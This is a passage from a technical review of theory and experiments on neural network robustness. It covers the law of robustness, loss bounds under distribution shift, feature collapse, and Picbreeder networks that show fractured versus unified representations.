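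Enough parameters make a smooth fit possible, but a smooth fit can still be little more than a lookup table of the training data. Bubeck and Sellke show that the law is nearly tight by constructing a function that stores all the training inputs and labels, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and places a smooth bump around each input with its label as the height. This function has a small Lipschitz constant, but it returns zero for every input farther than 1 from all the training inputs.

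The law also applies to the whole network, so a bound of 28 is compatible with a smooth encoder and a steep readout.

### What the law assumes

The lower limit depends on label noise, because without it a smooth function might fit every label. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of labels in the most-cited datasets are wrong. Bubeck and Sellke suggest also counting the hard part of a clean task as noise, but they offer this as an interpretation rather than a theorem.

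Isoperimetry holds for high-dimensional Gaussians and for uniform distributions on spheres. The law also covers mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, but it is not known whether photographs fit either description. Wu and colleagues dropped the assumption and obtained two weaker limits for any inputs in a bounded region. The first, √(n/p), is only 1 when p = n. The second, n^(1/d), applies however many parameters the network has, because when many points share a small space, some with different labels must be close together. For MNIST's 784 pixels the second limit is 1.01, which is too small to matter, but if the images effectively varied in only 10 dimensions it would be about 3.

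The theorem also requires weights of limited size. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate the law. For two-layer networks with piecewise linear units, Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that no limit on the weights is necessary, although the bound is weaker by one logarithmic factor. This holds because a kink in the function, where one unit switches on, cannot be cancelled by kinks elsewhere, so a function with small slopes can have only small changes in slope at its kinks. The bound can also be stated using k, the number of distinct surfaces on which the function bends, instead of the number of parameters. L must then be at least of order √(n/(k + 1)), so a two-layer network with few such surfaces must be steep to fit noisy labels. With 60,000 noisy labels and 599 surfaces, for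 example, the bound is 10, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

The ignored constants are large. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives an explicit version of the law with a factor of ε/512, where ε is at most 1. This factor reduces the MNIST figure of 28 to below 0.06, even before the logarithm is included. A bound that low restricts nothing, because any function that fits two inputs 1.4 apart with labels −1 and 1 must already reach a slope of 1.4. The constants in a proof are often far from the best possible, but the theorem is evidence about how steepness scales with n, d and p, not about how steep a particular network is. The paper also extends the law to input distributions with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows. For these, the rate stays the same only up to about 16 parameters per training example, far fewer than the 784 at which the MNIST bound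 reaches 1.

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with adversarially trained MNIST networks from earlier work, whose accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. If MNIST has an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts that 1 to 10 million parameters are needed, which roughly agrees with those results. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, they predicted that robust models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. But Wu and colleagues cite ImageNet models with 10 to 100 million parameters as already fitting the data robustly, which is consistent with their own weaker limit. The two groups do not apply a common standard of robustness, so these figures do not show which law is correct.

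### Classifiers, and errors on new inputs

Von Berg and colleagues extended the law to classifiers, whose outputs jump from one class to another, by replacing the Lipschitz constant with class stability, the average distance to the decision boundary. They proved, again assuming isoperimetry, that if a classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest error achievable on the distribution, its class stability is at most √(p/(nd)), up to constants. For MNIST with p = n, √(p/(nd)) is 1/28, or about 0.036. In their experiments, stability also rose with width in networks built from step units, which output only two values and have no useful slope.

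Both versions of the law concern a network that has fitted its training set. What this implies for new inputs is the subject of More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*. They consider robust loss, the squared error after an attacker has moved each input by up to a distance ρ. If T is the ordinary training loss, the robust loss on new inputs exceeds the robust training loss by at least

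σ² − (√T + Lρ)².

If σ² = 0.25, T = 0.04 and ρ = 0.1, a network with L = 1 has a gap of at least 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. At L = 3, the lower bound is zero. So a network that has fitted noise smoothly has a misleadingly low robust training loss, because its output stays near the memorised label when the input moves slightly away from a training input.

With enough data, training and test losses must agree for all functions of a given smoothness, so the gap in this example must close, which requires L to be at least 3. More and colleagues use this argument to derive a lower limit on L that depends on the size of the attack. Over the whole class of smooth functions, they recover the n^(1/d) limit of Wu and colleagues. Neither limit involves the number of parameters. "Enough data" is a demanding condition, because the losses converge at a rate of n^(−1/d), which is still 0.99 for 60,000 inputs in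 784 dimensions. The result is therefore informative only if the data are effectively low-dimensional. It also covers only one kind of shift, worst-case perturbations of inputs from the training distribution.

### Spikes at mislabelled points

When a network fits a few wrong labels, its function may be steep in only a tiny part of the input space. For example, 1,000 training inputs might be scattered at random between 0 and 1, where the correct label is 0 everywhere but 33 of the inputs are wrongly labeled 1. A function can fit all the labels by staying at 0 except for a spike to 1, 0.0001 wide, at each mislabeled input. The slope on the sides of a spike is 20,000, but the spikes cover only 0.33% of the interval, so ordinary test accuracy barely falls. But an attacker who can move an input by 0.01 can reach a spike from about half of the interval.

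More data make this worse. With 10,000 inputs, 330 wrong labels and spikes a tenth as wide, the spikes still cover 0.33% of the interval, but the attacker can now reach one from almost anywhere. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, call this effect the curse of sample size and proved that no method of fitting the data exactly avoids it. The lowest achievable error under attack gains an extra term,

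average over x of E[ max (|ξᵢ| − δ)₊² ],

where the maximum runs over the training points within the attacker's reach of x, ξᵢ is the label noise at point i, δ is how far the fit may miss each label, and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. The attacker simply moves to the noisiest training point nearby. If δ is large enough, the term vanishes. Without an attacker, fitting the data exactly costs nothing in the rate at which the best achievable error falls.

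Peng and Yang suggest that exact fitting may be a key reason why deep networks are fragile. That is plausible for data with few effective dimensions, where crowded points force narrow spikes. In 784 dimensions, a small ball around a test image will seldom contain any training image, so the extra term may be close to zero. As in the bump construction, a network with enough parameters can also fit distant points with wide, gentle bumps. A shortage of parameters can still force narrow spikes in high dimensions.

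Stopping training early avoids the problem. Bubeck and Sellke point out that their law no longer applies if training ends once the error reaches the noise level. In *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) proved a sharper result for networks so wide that their weights barely move during training, which the neural tangent kernel then describes well. These networks achieve the best possible rate of error under attack if training stops at the right time, but that error diverges if training continues into overfitting. The same analysis covers a predictor that Haas and colleagues designed to fit noisy data with narrow spikes. Its ordinary error tends to zero as data accumulate, but its error under attack becomes infinite after a finite training time.

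### More features than dimensions

Concepts can interfere with each other even without label noise, because a layer may have too few dimensions for everything it encodes. Suppose a network represents each feature, such as a colour or a texture, as a direction in latent space. A layer with two units can hold only two directions at right angles. To represent three features, it can place them 120 degrees apart, so that each pair overlaps by cos 120° = −0.5. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

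When only one feature is present, with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU unit sets the negative readings to zero, so the result is correct. When two features are present, each one's reading falls to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half the correct value. If each feature appears in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, a given pair appears together in one input in 10,000. Because this error is so rare, training on average error favors this arrangement over dropping one feature completely. The arrangement works well on the training distribution but poorly on inputs in which rare features often occur together. It is also a simple mechanism for entanglement in the sense of Kumar and colleagues.

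Small overlaps can also add up. Suppose 1,000 other features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, and an attacker changes each of them by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the target's reading. The reading rises by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.5, even though the attacker hasn't changed the target feature itself. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tests this idea in small models by varying how rarely features occur, which controls how many features the model packs into each dimension. Vulnerability to attack rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip when features shared a dimension in opposite pairs. The dip probably occurs because each feature then interferes with only one other, and the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it.

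The number of features per dimension is therefore not enough to predict vulnerability. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from toy models and vision transformers, which are image networks that use self-attention. The rarity of features and the correlations between them determined how their directions were arranged. This arrangement helped predict which classes were easy to attack and whether an attack on one network would work on another. These experiments show that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but they don't show that it is necessary. Most of the evidence comes from simplified models, where researchers know what the features are.

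### The preference for low frequencies

Networks would do much worse if training had no bias towards simple functions. Gradient descent tends to fit slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones, which is known as spectral bias. In very wide networks trained on squared error, the remaining error splits into independent patterns, and the error in pattern k shrinks as exp(−λₖt), where t is training time. The rate λₖ is smaller for patterns of higher frequency. If it falls as 1/k², for example, a wave with ten times the frequency takes a hundred times as long to fit.

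This helps explain why training on the eleven points of the earlier example is more likely to yield f(x) = x than the version with an added sine. The straight line has low frequency, so a network that starts near zero fits it early. After that, no error remains at any training point, so nothing pushes the network to add a wave. But if the starting weights happen to produce a wave that is zero at all the training points, nothing pushes the network to remove it either.

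Spectral bias also explains why early stopping protects against spikes. A single wrong label among correct neighbours is a high-frequency pattern, so the network fits most of it late. In Hou and colleagues' formal account of this bias, the functions that their idealised networks can fit form a Sobolev space, where the penalty on a component with frequency ξ grows as (1 + ξ²)^s for some smoothness exponent s. If the labels are noisy, even the function that fits all the data with the lowest total penalty is vulnerable to attack, because fitting those labels requires sharp changes.

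A smooth function also does not imply a well-organised latent space. As Patel and Montúfar note, networks in this very wide regime tend towards smooth fits while their linear regions hardly change during training. Their hidden layers stay close to their random starting state, and most of the fitting happens in the readout. When the hidden layers change substantially, the regions move a great deal, and in some cases training favours functions with few regions.

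### Simplification late in training

Some networks continue to change long after they have fitted the training data. In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. The networks reached near-zero training error early but gave correct answers to new problems only after much more training, a delay the researchers called grokking. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, looked for a similar delay in resistance to adversarial examples. A ResNet-18, a standard image network, already classified ordinary CIFAR-10 images well when its accuracy on adversarial examples began to rise, after about 10,000 training steps. By 200,000 steps, it was almost as accurate on adversarial examples as on ordinary images.

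They also tracked local complexity by counting the units that switch on or off within a small neighbourhood of each input. Local complexity usually fell at first, rose while the network was fitting the training data, and fell again much later. In a four-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, they computed the exact boundaries between linear regions on a two-dimensional slice through three training images. When local complexity fell for the second time, these boundaries moved away from the images and gathered around the decision boundary. The network's function became nearly linear around the data, with sharp changes between classes.

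This is compatible with the law of robustness, which constrains a network's steepest slope anywhere (its Lipschitz constant). A network can become flatter around its data while this constant stays the same or rises. Some of the measured robustness may also reflect a weaker attack, because the attack follows gradients, and these are small where the function is flat.

The word "always" in the title is too strong, because the delayed robustness disappeared or came much later with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the statistics of each training batch. When Humayun and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation on the full ImageNet collection, its local complexity kept rising throughout training. They argue that batch normalisation, which is common in image networks, pulls the boundaries towards the training data. Weight decay sometimes hastened the late fall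 in local complexity and sometimes delayed it, although Patel and Montúfar's bound gives a reason to expect it to help. Adding correctly labelled digits made the fall come earlier, while adding randomly labelled ones delayed it, as one would expect if memorising labels requires extra boundaries near the data. Why the fall comes so late remains unexplained.

### Neural collapse and lost variation

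In 2020, Papyan and colleagues described neural collapse, a related simplification in latent space. Late in training, the last-layer activations of examples in the same class converge towards a single point.

The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, encourages this. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With two classes, if the correct class's score leads by m, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). This is 0.127 at m = 2 and 0.0067 at m = 5 but never reaches zero, so training continues to change the network after every answer is correct. The curve also flattens as m grows, so uneven leads give a higher average loss than equal leads with the same mean. Two examples with leads of 1 and 9 have an average loss of 0.157. If both moved to the midpoint between their latent points, a linear readout would give each a lead of 5, and the average loss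 would fall to 0.0067. For a fixed linear readout, moving every example in a class to the class's average point never increases the loss.

When a class collapses, the network's function becomes flat around that class's training examples. This is consistent with boundaries moving towards the edges between classes, although Humayun and colleagues did not test whether the two are connected. But collapse also shrinks all the differences within a class that the labels do not record. If a network is trained to tell cats from dogs, keeping breeds apart in its last layer does not lower its training loss, but a later task may depend on the breed.

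According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), two networks whose representations agree on a detailed task also agree on any coarser task that follows from it. For example, networks that agree on breeds also agree on species. The reverse does not hold, because networks trained to identify species may each have discarded different details about breeds. Test accuracy on the species labels will not show which details are missing.

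A linear probe can still recover a difference that has shrunk, provided that noise has not swamped it. If the distance between breeds is now a hundredth of what it was, for example, the probe can multiply it by a hundred. Earlier layers may also retain differences that are missing from the last layer.

The linear networks that Braun and colleagues study can lose information completely. For example, a task's answer may depend on x₁ alone, while x₂ varies freely in the training data. Some solutions carry x₂ into the hidden layer, where the readout ignores it. The solution with the smallest weights drops x₂ entirely. This makes its latent space tidier, but no readout can recover x₂ if a new task needs it.

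## Theory: when irregularity leads to errors on shifted inputs

The law of robustness gives one reason for a network to be steep, but steepness causes errors only when the function is wrong at the new inputs. A simple inequality limits how much the average loss can rise when the inputs shift. This inequality concerns roughness, not fracture or the shape of the latent space.

### A limit on the rise in loss

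Suppose a trained network is split into an encoder and a readout, and let e(z) be the average loss on inputs whose latent point is z. Assume that e changes by at most L per unit of latent distance, and that the shift leaves e unchanged because inputs at a given latent point still have the same labels. The shift then affects the loss only by moving the latent points.

The Wasserstein distance W measures how far the latent points move. Each way of pairing the old points with the new ones, using each point once, gives an average distance between partners, and W is the smallest such average. W is 0.2 if every point moves right by 0.2, and also if one point in five moves right by 1 while the rest stay put.

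For a pair z and z′, the loss e(z′) is at most e(z) + L‖z′ − z‖. Averaging over all pairs shows that the loss rises by at most L times the average distance between partners. This is true of every pairing, including the one with the shortest average distance, so

new loss ≤ old loss + L · W.

*Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) proves a version of the inequality in this way. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) defines W equivalently as the largest difference between the old and new averages of any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The function e/L meets this condition, so its old and new averages differ by at most W.

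With W = 0.2 and L = 0.5, the loss can rise by at most 0.1. Raising L to 5 raises this bound to 1.0, which is uninformative if the loss cannot exceed 1.

A large L allows large errors on shifted inputs but does not guarantee them. Suppose the readout is the earlier function g(x) = x + 0.8 sin(2πx) and the inputs themselves are the latent points. The absolute error is 0.8|sin(2πx)|, so L is about 5, and the error is zero on the training points 0 to 10. Moving every point by 0.2 raises the error to 0.76, close to the limit of 1.0, but moving every point by 0.5 leaves it at zero, although the limit is now 2.5. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) show by example in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that the linear dependence on distance cannot be improved in general. They also analyse robust satisficing, a training method that replaces L in their bound with a smaller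 sensitivity but adds a penalty term that grows as the method tolerates a higher baseline loss.

A rough encoder can increase the W term in the inequality. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) explains that a map with Lipschitz constant K can increase the distance between two distributions by at most a factor of K. If K = 10, an input shift of 0.02 can therefore become a latent shift of 0.2. The product L · W also avoids the scale problem of raw Lipschitz constants. If we multiply every latent coordinate by 10 and let the readout undo it, W becomes ten times larger and L ten times smaller, so the product doesn't change.

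### What L has to include

The loss at a latent point depends on both the correct label there and the network's output. Suppose the correct label is 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z, and the readout always returns 0. The readout is flat, but if the z values of all the inputs move from just below zero to just above it, the error jumps from 0 to 1. Anjidani and colleagues state their smoothness assumption with the label held fixed, which does not exclude this case.

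Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, allow for such labels with a separate term. They assume that every predictor the network might learn has a Lipschitz constant of at most K. The absolute difference between any two of these predictors then has one of at most 2K, and their bound is

new error ≤ old error + 2K · W + λ,

where λ is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any of these predictors can reach. In the example, no smooth predictor can return 0 just below zero and 1 just above it, so λ is close to 1.

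Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, compare the labels directly instead. For absolute error their bound is

new error ≤ old error + Lᵣ · W + C,

where Lᵣ is the readout's Lipschitz constant and C is the average difference between the labels of paired points. They compute W with a small extra term that makes the best pairing unique. In the example with the flat readout, Lᵣ is 0 and C is 1, so the bound correctly allows the error to reach 1. C covers both a change in the labelling rule and an unchanged rule whose labels differ between partners.

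These quantities are difficult to estimate. In many dimensions, two samples from the same distribution look far apart, and the spurious distance shrinks only as N^(−1/d) for N points in d dimensions. In 70 dimensions, ten times as much data reduces it by about 3%. Chen and Xia correct for this by splitting each sample in half and subtracting the distance between halves of the same sample. The Lipschitz constant of a whole network is also impractical to compute, so Anjidani and colleagues use the 99th percentile of the loss gradient on held-out inputs. Because a percentile cannot exceed the maximum, this estimate does not guarantee an upper bound. It may be far too low for networks like those of Humayun and colleagues, which were flat around the data and steep farther away.

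Chen and Xia tested their bound on latent points just before a network's last layer, where the readout is linear and its constant is easy to compute. On ColoredMNIST, where the colours of handwritten digits shift, the estimated bound followed the test error closely during training. On PACS, where objects appear in different visual styles, the bound was much looser but still rose and fell with the error. This is decent evidence that the bound measures something relevant. However, computing C requires labels for the new inputs, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly, so the bound is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one.

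### Where the argument breaks

The clearest exception is a change in the labelling rule. Chen and Xia trained a small network to predict the stability of mutated enzymes from 60 enzyme families and tested it on 120 others. They attribute its failures mainly to differences between families in how features relate to stability. A smoother encoder would not have fixed this problem.

An encoder can also break the assumption when the rule that assigns labels to inputs stays the same. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give an example with inputs in a square centred on zero. The label is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. The training inputs fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and the new inputs fill the other two. An encoder that keeps only the horizontal coordinate allows perfect training accuracy, because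 every training input on the left has label 1 and every one on the right has label 0. The training and new latent points have the same distribution, so W = 0, but the network gets every new input wrong. With an encoder that keeps only the vertical coordinate, the training error and W are the same, but the network gets every new input right.

The horizontal coordinate is a spurious feature that the network can use smoothly, because a gently sloping readout is enough if the inputs are not close to the dividing lines. The failure comes from which information the encoder keeps, and neither L nor W measures this.

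Researchers have used the inequality to design training methods. Shen and colleagues trained an encoder to fit labelled data while reducing W between those data and unlabelled inputs from a new source. On 12 transfers between categories of Amazon reviews, average accuracy rose from 77.8% to 82.4%. However, the square shows that low training error and W = 0 do not guarantee low error on the new source. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a cruder example, an encoder that maps everything to one point. This encoder also makes W zero, but it is easier to catch because it usually fails on the training data too.

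Finally, a large enough shift makes the bound uninformative for any function that isn't constant. With L = 0.5 and a loss of at most 1, this already happens at W = 2.

### Feature collapse

An encoder can also be too flat. Suppose an input has two numbers, the label depends only on the first, and the encoder discards the second. This encoder is smooth, with a Lipschitz constant of 1. But if the second number was always near 0 in training and is 40 in a new input, the encoder maps the new input to the same latent point as a typical input with the same first number. A method that uses only the latent space therefore can't detect that the new input is unusual.

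In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) describe this problem, feature collapse, as a network mapping unfamiliar inputs to regions of latent space that familiar inputs occupy. It has the same cause as over-compression in trained classifiers. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) illustrates feature collapse with networks trained to separate two crescent-shaped classes. The networks had the same test accuracy, so it was impossible to tell from accuracy which of them had collapsed.

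That paper and *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argue that a smaller Lipschitz constant makes collapse worse because the outputs concentrate more tightly around their mean. This argument is incomplete, since dividing every latent coordinate by 10 also concentrates the points but merges none of them. Collapse depends on how much an encoder shrinks some differences relative to others.

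The proposed remedy is a two-sided, or bi-Lipschitz, condition on the encoder h:

K₁ ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ K₂ ‖x − y‖.

The upper limit keeps the encoder smooth, and the lower limit keeps the latent points of different inputs apart. With K₁ = 0.5 and K₂ = 2, inputs that are 3 apart must have latent points between 1.5 and 6 apart.

A common way to encourage a network to preserve distances between inputs is to use residual layers, which add a correction u(x) to their input x. If u has a Lipschitz constant c below 1, the correction changes the distance between two inputs by at most a fraction c, so the layer multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. Spectral normalisation limits c by dividing a layer's weights by the most they can stretch any input. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth: for ten layers with c = 0.5, the factor is only guaranteed to lie between about 0.001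 and 58.

The lower limit also cannot hold for every possible image, because a continuous map from 784 pixels to 128 latent coordinates must send some different inputs to the same point. It can hold at best on a smaller set, such as realistic images. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of novelty, since a slightly shifted photograph can differ from the original in thousands of pixels.

### Does the two-sided condition help?

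Early results were encouraging. Mukhoti and colleagues trained residual networks with spectral normalisation on CIFAR-10, fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each class's latent points, and treated inputs in sparse regions as unfamiliar. The AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one (50% is chance). When the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, the method's AUROC was 97.9%, compared with 94.4% for an ordinary network's own uncertainty and 97.7% for an ensemble of five networks. On CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects, the method reached 91.3%, compared with 89.4% for the ordinary network and 92.1% for the ensemble. But the method changed both the encoder and the way of scoring novelty, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the two-sided condition.

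*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) describes a network whose two constants the designer can set directly. After training on pictures of clothing, the network was better than an earlier method at recognising digits and letters as unfamiliar. These are easy distinctions on small images.

A method that detects unfamiliar inputs also may not predict when a network will be wrong. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested several such methods on corrupted images and on scenes from a driving simulator. The methods detected unfamiliar inputs well, but their uncertainty was a poor guide to the network's performance as the shift grew. The strength of some of the constraints correlated only weakly with either detection or how well uncertainty tracked performance.

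*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) tested the condition more directly by training networks with and without it. The condition reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. Detection improved on simple tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or on medical images of tissue. Accuracy on shifted inputs fell. For example, in networks trained on ordinary MNIST and tested on coloured digits, forcing the encoder to keep colour made predictions worse.

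That cost follows from what the condition requires. An encoder that ignores colour produces the same representation whatever the colour is, so an unusual colour can't be detected from the representation or cause an error through it.

The opposite intervention, pulling each class into a tight cluster, has not worked well either. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) finds that a penalty with this effect harms detection. The paper's own method works better, although it scales latent points to equal length, which also encourages collapse. It uses features from several layers, so it may pick up differences that the last layer has lost.

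### Drift towards a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) found that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions often moved towards a single constant. This constant was close to the best answer a network could give without seeing the input, which is the frequency of each class in the training data for a classifier and the average label for a network trained on squared error. Discussions of jagged latent spaces often assume instead that strange inputs produce erratic, overconfident answers.

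They tested eight datasets, including corrupted photographs, sketches, faces and product reviews. To measure the size of a shift, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the training inputs from the new ones. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the network's predictions generally came to the constant. The pattern held for image networks and a small language model, and for three different loss functions. The evidence from product reviews is weaker because they kept only the shifted reviews that the network misclassified, and predictions on misclassified inputs tend to be less confident even without a shift.

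The later layers respond strongly to only a few directions in latent space. Activations from familiar inputs mostly lie along those directions, while activations from unfamiliar inputs align with them less. The signal from an unfamiliar input therefore shrinks from layer to layer, until the biases, which do not depend on the input, dominate the output. Suppose 70% of training examples belong to class A, and the biases alone give A a logit lead of 0.85, or a probability of 70%. A familiar input that adds 5 to the lead raises the probability to 99.7%, while an unfamiliar one that adds only 0.2 raises it to 74%.

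Kang and colleagues observed both parts of this process. As they rotated digits or added noise to photographs, activations in later layers shrank. Setting a late layer's signal to zero produced an output close to the constant. They also proved, for simplified deep networks, that activations outside a very narrow set of directions lead to small outputs.

Adversarial examples were one exception. They produced larger activations than ordinary images and moved predictions away from the constant, probably because an attacker selects changes that align with the weights. Speckled noise was another, in a network that estimates age from faces. It moved predictions away from the constant, while blur moved them towards it. The network gave older ages to noisier faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, which would make the errors systematic rather than random.

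Mukhoti and colleagues report results that look less orderly: when they trained several networks on the same digits and showed them pictures of clothing, one network could be confident about a picture while another was uncertain about it. Kang and colleagues measured the drift as an average over many inputs, so the two findings are compatible if individual predictions still vary. Feature collapse and shrinking activations can also occur in the same network. An unfamiliar input that contains a familiar cue may be represented close to familiar inputs, whereas one without such cues produces weak activations.

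A more recent result also suggests that activation size carries information about novelty. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares the curvature at the latent points of familiar and unfamiliar images from a 200-class version of ImageNet. The two groups had different curvature, but scaling every latent point to the same length almost eliminated the difference.

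Drifting towards a constant prediction can make a network's errors less harmful, even though it does not make the network accurate. Kang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 to predict the reward for each possible action: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the constant prediction is −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining. The network abstained more often as they added noise to the images. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained under the same rewards, because its constant prediction is a set of class frequencies, which does not include abstaining.

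## Experiments on small networks whose every unit can be seen

Neither the bounds on errors under shift nor the standard measures capture fracture, so researchers have to look for it in what a network's units compute. Because this is hard when there are millions of units, the main evidence for fracture comes from tiny networks that each draw a single picture.

### Networks that draw one picture

A compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. Its inputs are the coordinates x and y, which run from −1 to 1, the distance from the centre and a constant, and its outputs are hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces an image. Because the inputs depend only on pixel position, this image shows the network's output for every input. We can draw any hidden unit in the same way, shading each pixel by the unit's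 activation there, to show one latent coordinate across all inputs.

Suppose an image should be dark in the middle and equally bright at the left and right edges, with brightness |x| at horizontal position x. One network computes |x| in a single unit and multiplies it by a weight v = 1. Another uses one unit for the left half, max(−x, 0), and one for the right half, max(x, 0), and adds them with weights v₁ = v₂ = 1. Both networks produce the same image, but raising v to 1.2 brightens both edges, while raising v₁ to 1.2 brightens only the left one. The first network is unified in the sense of Kumar and colleagues because it encodes the symmetry once. The second is fractured because it computes the halves separately, and they match only when v₁ = v₂.

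### Picbreeder

The best-known unified examples come from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures from 2008 until about 2016. A user saw 15 images, each drawn by its own CPPN, and picked one or more as parents. The site then made the next 15 by randomly altering the parents' networks. Some alterations changed weights and others added units or connections, so the networks, which started small, grew. Users could publish a picture, and others could continue breeding from it.

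The networks evolved without a set target. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) trace one published image of a car back through images of a frog, an eye and a face. Kumar and colleagues focus on an image of a skull. Left-right symmetry appeared in its ancestry between steps 20 and 36, long before any image resembled a skull. A rough face with eyes and a mouth also appeared before the skull, and later networks inherited both the symmetry and the face.

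### One skull drawn by two networks

The evolved skull network's connections skip irregularly from unit to unit. Kumar and colleagues rearranged it into an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation, with extra units that carry values unchanged through the skipped layers. They then gave this layered architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. Training took 100,000 steps, each using every pixel of a 256 × 256 image, and the resulting skull looked the same as the original. Gradient descent had failed in all three attempts on the irregular wiring, so they used the layered architecture, which allows many connections that the evolved network did not use.

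The drawings of the hidden units differ greatly between the two networks. In the evolved network, only 24 units compute something new, and the rest pass values along. Symmetric patterns appear in the early layers and persist, and different units correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the units form an asymmetric patchwork of fine patterns through all 12 hidden layers, and the two sides of the image match only in the output.

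Superposition does not explain this disorder, because the evolved solution fits into the very same layers. Training could have found it and did not.

Kumar and colleagues also ran weight sweeps, in which they changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes an eye wink, while the picture remains a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorts the skull and breaks its symmetry. They chose the published examples to show both networks at their best and still represent most sweeps, and they released the full set so that others could check.

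A butterfly and an apple gave similar results. The evolved apple network has a weight that swings the stem around the top of the fruit and changes nothing else. In the trained apple network, weights that change the size of the apple also change its stem, and the colour of the stem varies with the background, so the representation is entangled as well as fractured.

### Looking along other axes

The units of a layer are only one set of axes for its latent space. The trained network might contain a tidy representation that looks messy because each unit mixes several clean features, and rotating the axes would then reveal it. To check, Kumar and colleagues found new axes for each layer using principal component analysis, which orders the axes by how much the activations vary along them. The new drawings were slightly better organised but still much less organised than those of the evolved network.

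Principal components are only one possible rotation, so another test varied a whole column of weights along a random direction, which is equivalent to changing a single weight after a random rotation of the axes. The evolved network still produced meaningful, symmetric variations, while the trained one produced distortions. Together, these tests make it unlikely that a hidden rotation explains the difference between the networks. The trained representation could still look simpler in curved coordinates, which the tests do not cover.

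Another possible explanation is that CPPNs combine sines, bell curves and other functions in one layer, whereas most networks use ReLU units throughout. When Kumar and colleagues trained standard ReLU networks on the same pictures, the hidden units showed recognisable skulls overlaid with erratic fine patterns that cancelled out by the final layer.

This kind of cancellation explains why small weight changes do so much damage. Suppose one unit computes the skull plus a pattern p, another computes the skull minus p, and the output averages them, so p cancels out. If the weight on the first unit rises by 10%, a twentieth of p appears in the picture.

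### Fragile weights and shifted inputs

The trained skull network received every pixel of the image during training, so the experiment includes no unfamiliar inputs. The two networks produce almost the same output at all 65,536 positions. Their outputs might differ between the pixels or beyond the edge of the picture, as in the sine example, but the comparison covers only the training pixels.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the hypothesis as the claim that two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still differ when someone intervenes on the network. In the skull experiment, the intervention is a change to a weight, which is different from a change to an input. Braun and colleagues showed that a linear network can tolerate noisy inputs without having the kind of representation that tolerates noisy weights.

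Fragile weights matter more directly when a network keeps learning, because learning changes the weights. If someone retrained each skull network on a few pixels to enlarge the left eye, the evolved network would probably enlarge the right eye too. The trained network would have to learn each change separately, and might damage other parts of the picture.

Picbreeder's selection process also favoured the evolved networks in this comparison. Users chose among pictures drawn by randomly altered networks. A network whose picture collapsed after most alterations would have produced few offspring worth choosing, so generations of selection favoured networks whose pictures stayed coherent when their weights changed. Weight sweeps measure this property. Gradient descent on a fixed image does not select for it, so its poor result is unsurprising. That result supports the claim that low training loss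 does not guarantee a unified representation, but it is much weaker evidence that gradient descent is especially prone to fracturing concepts.

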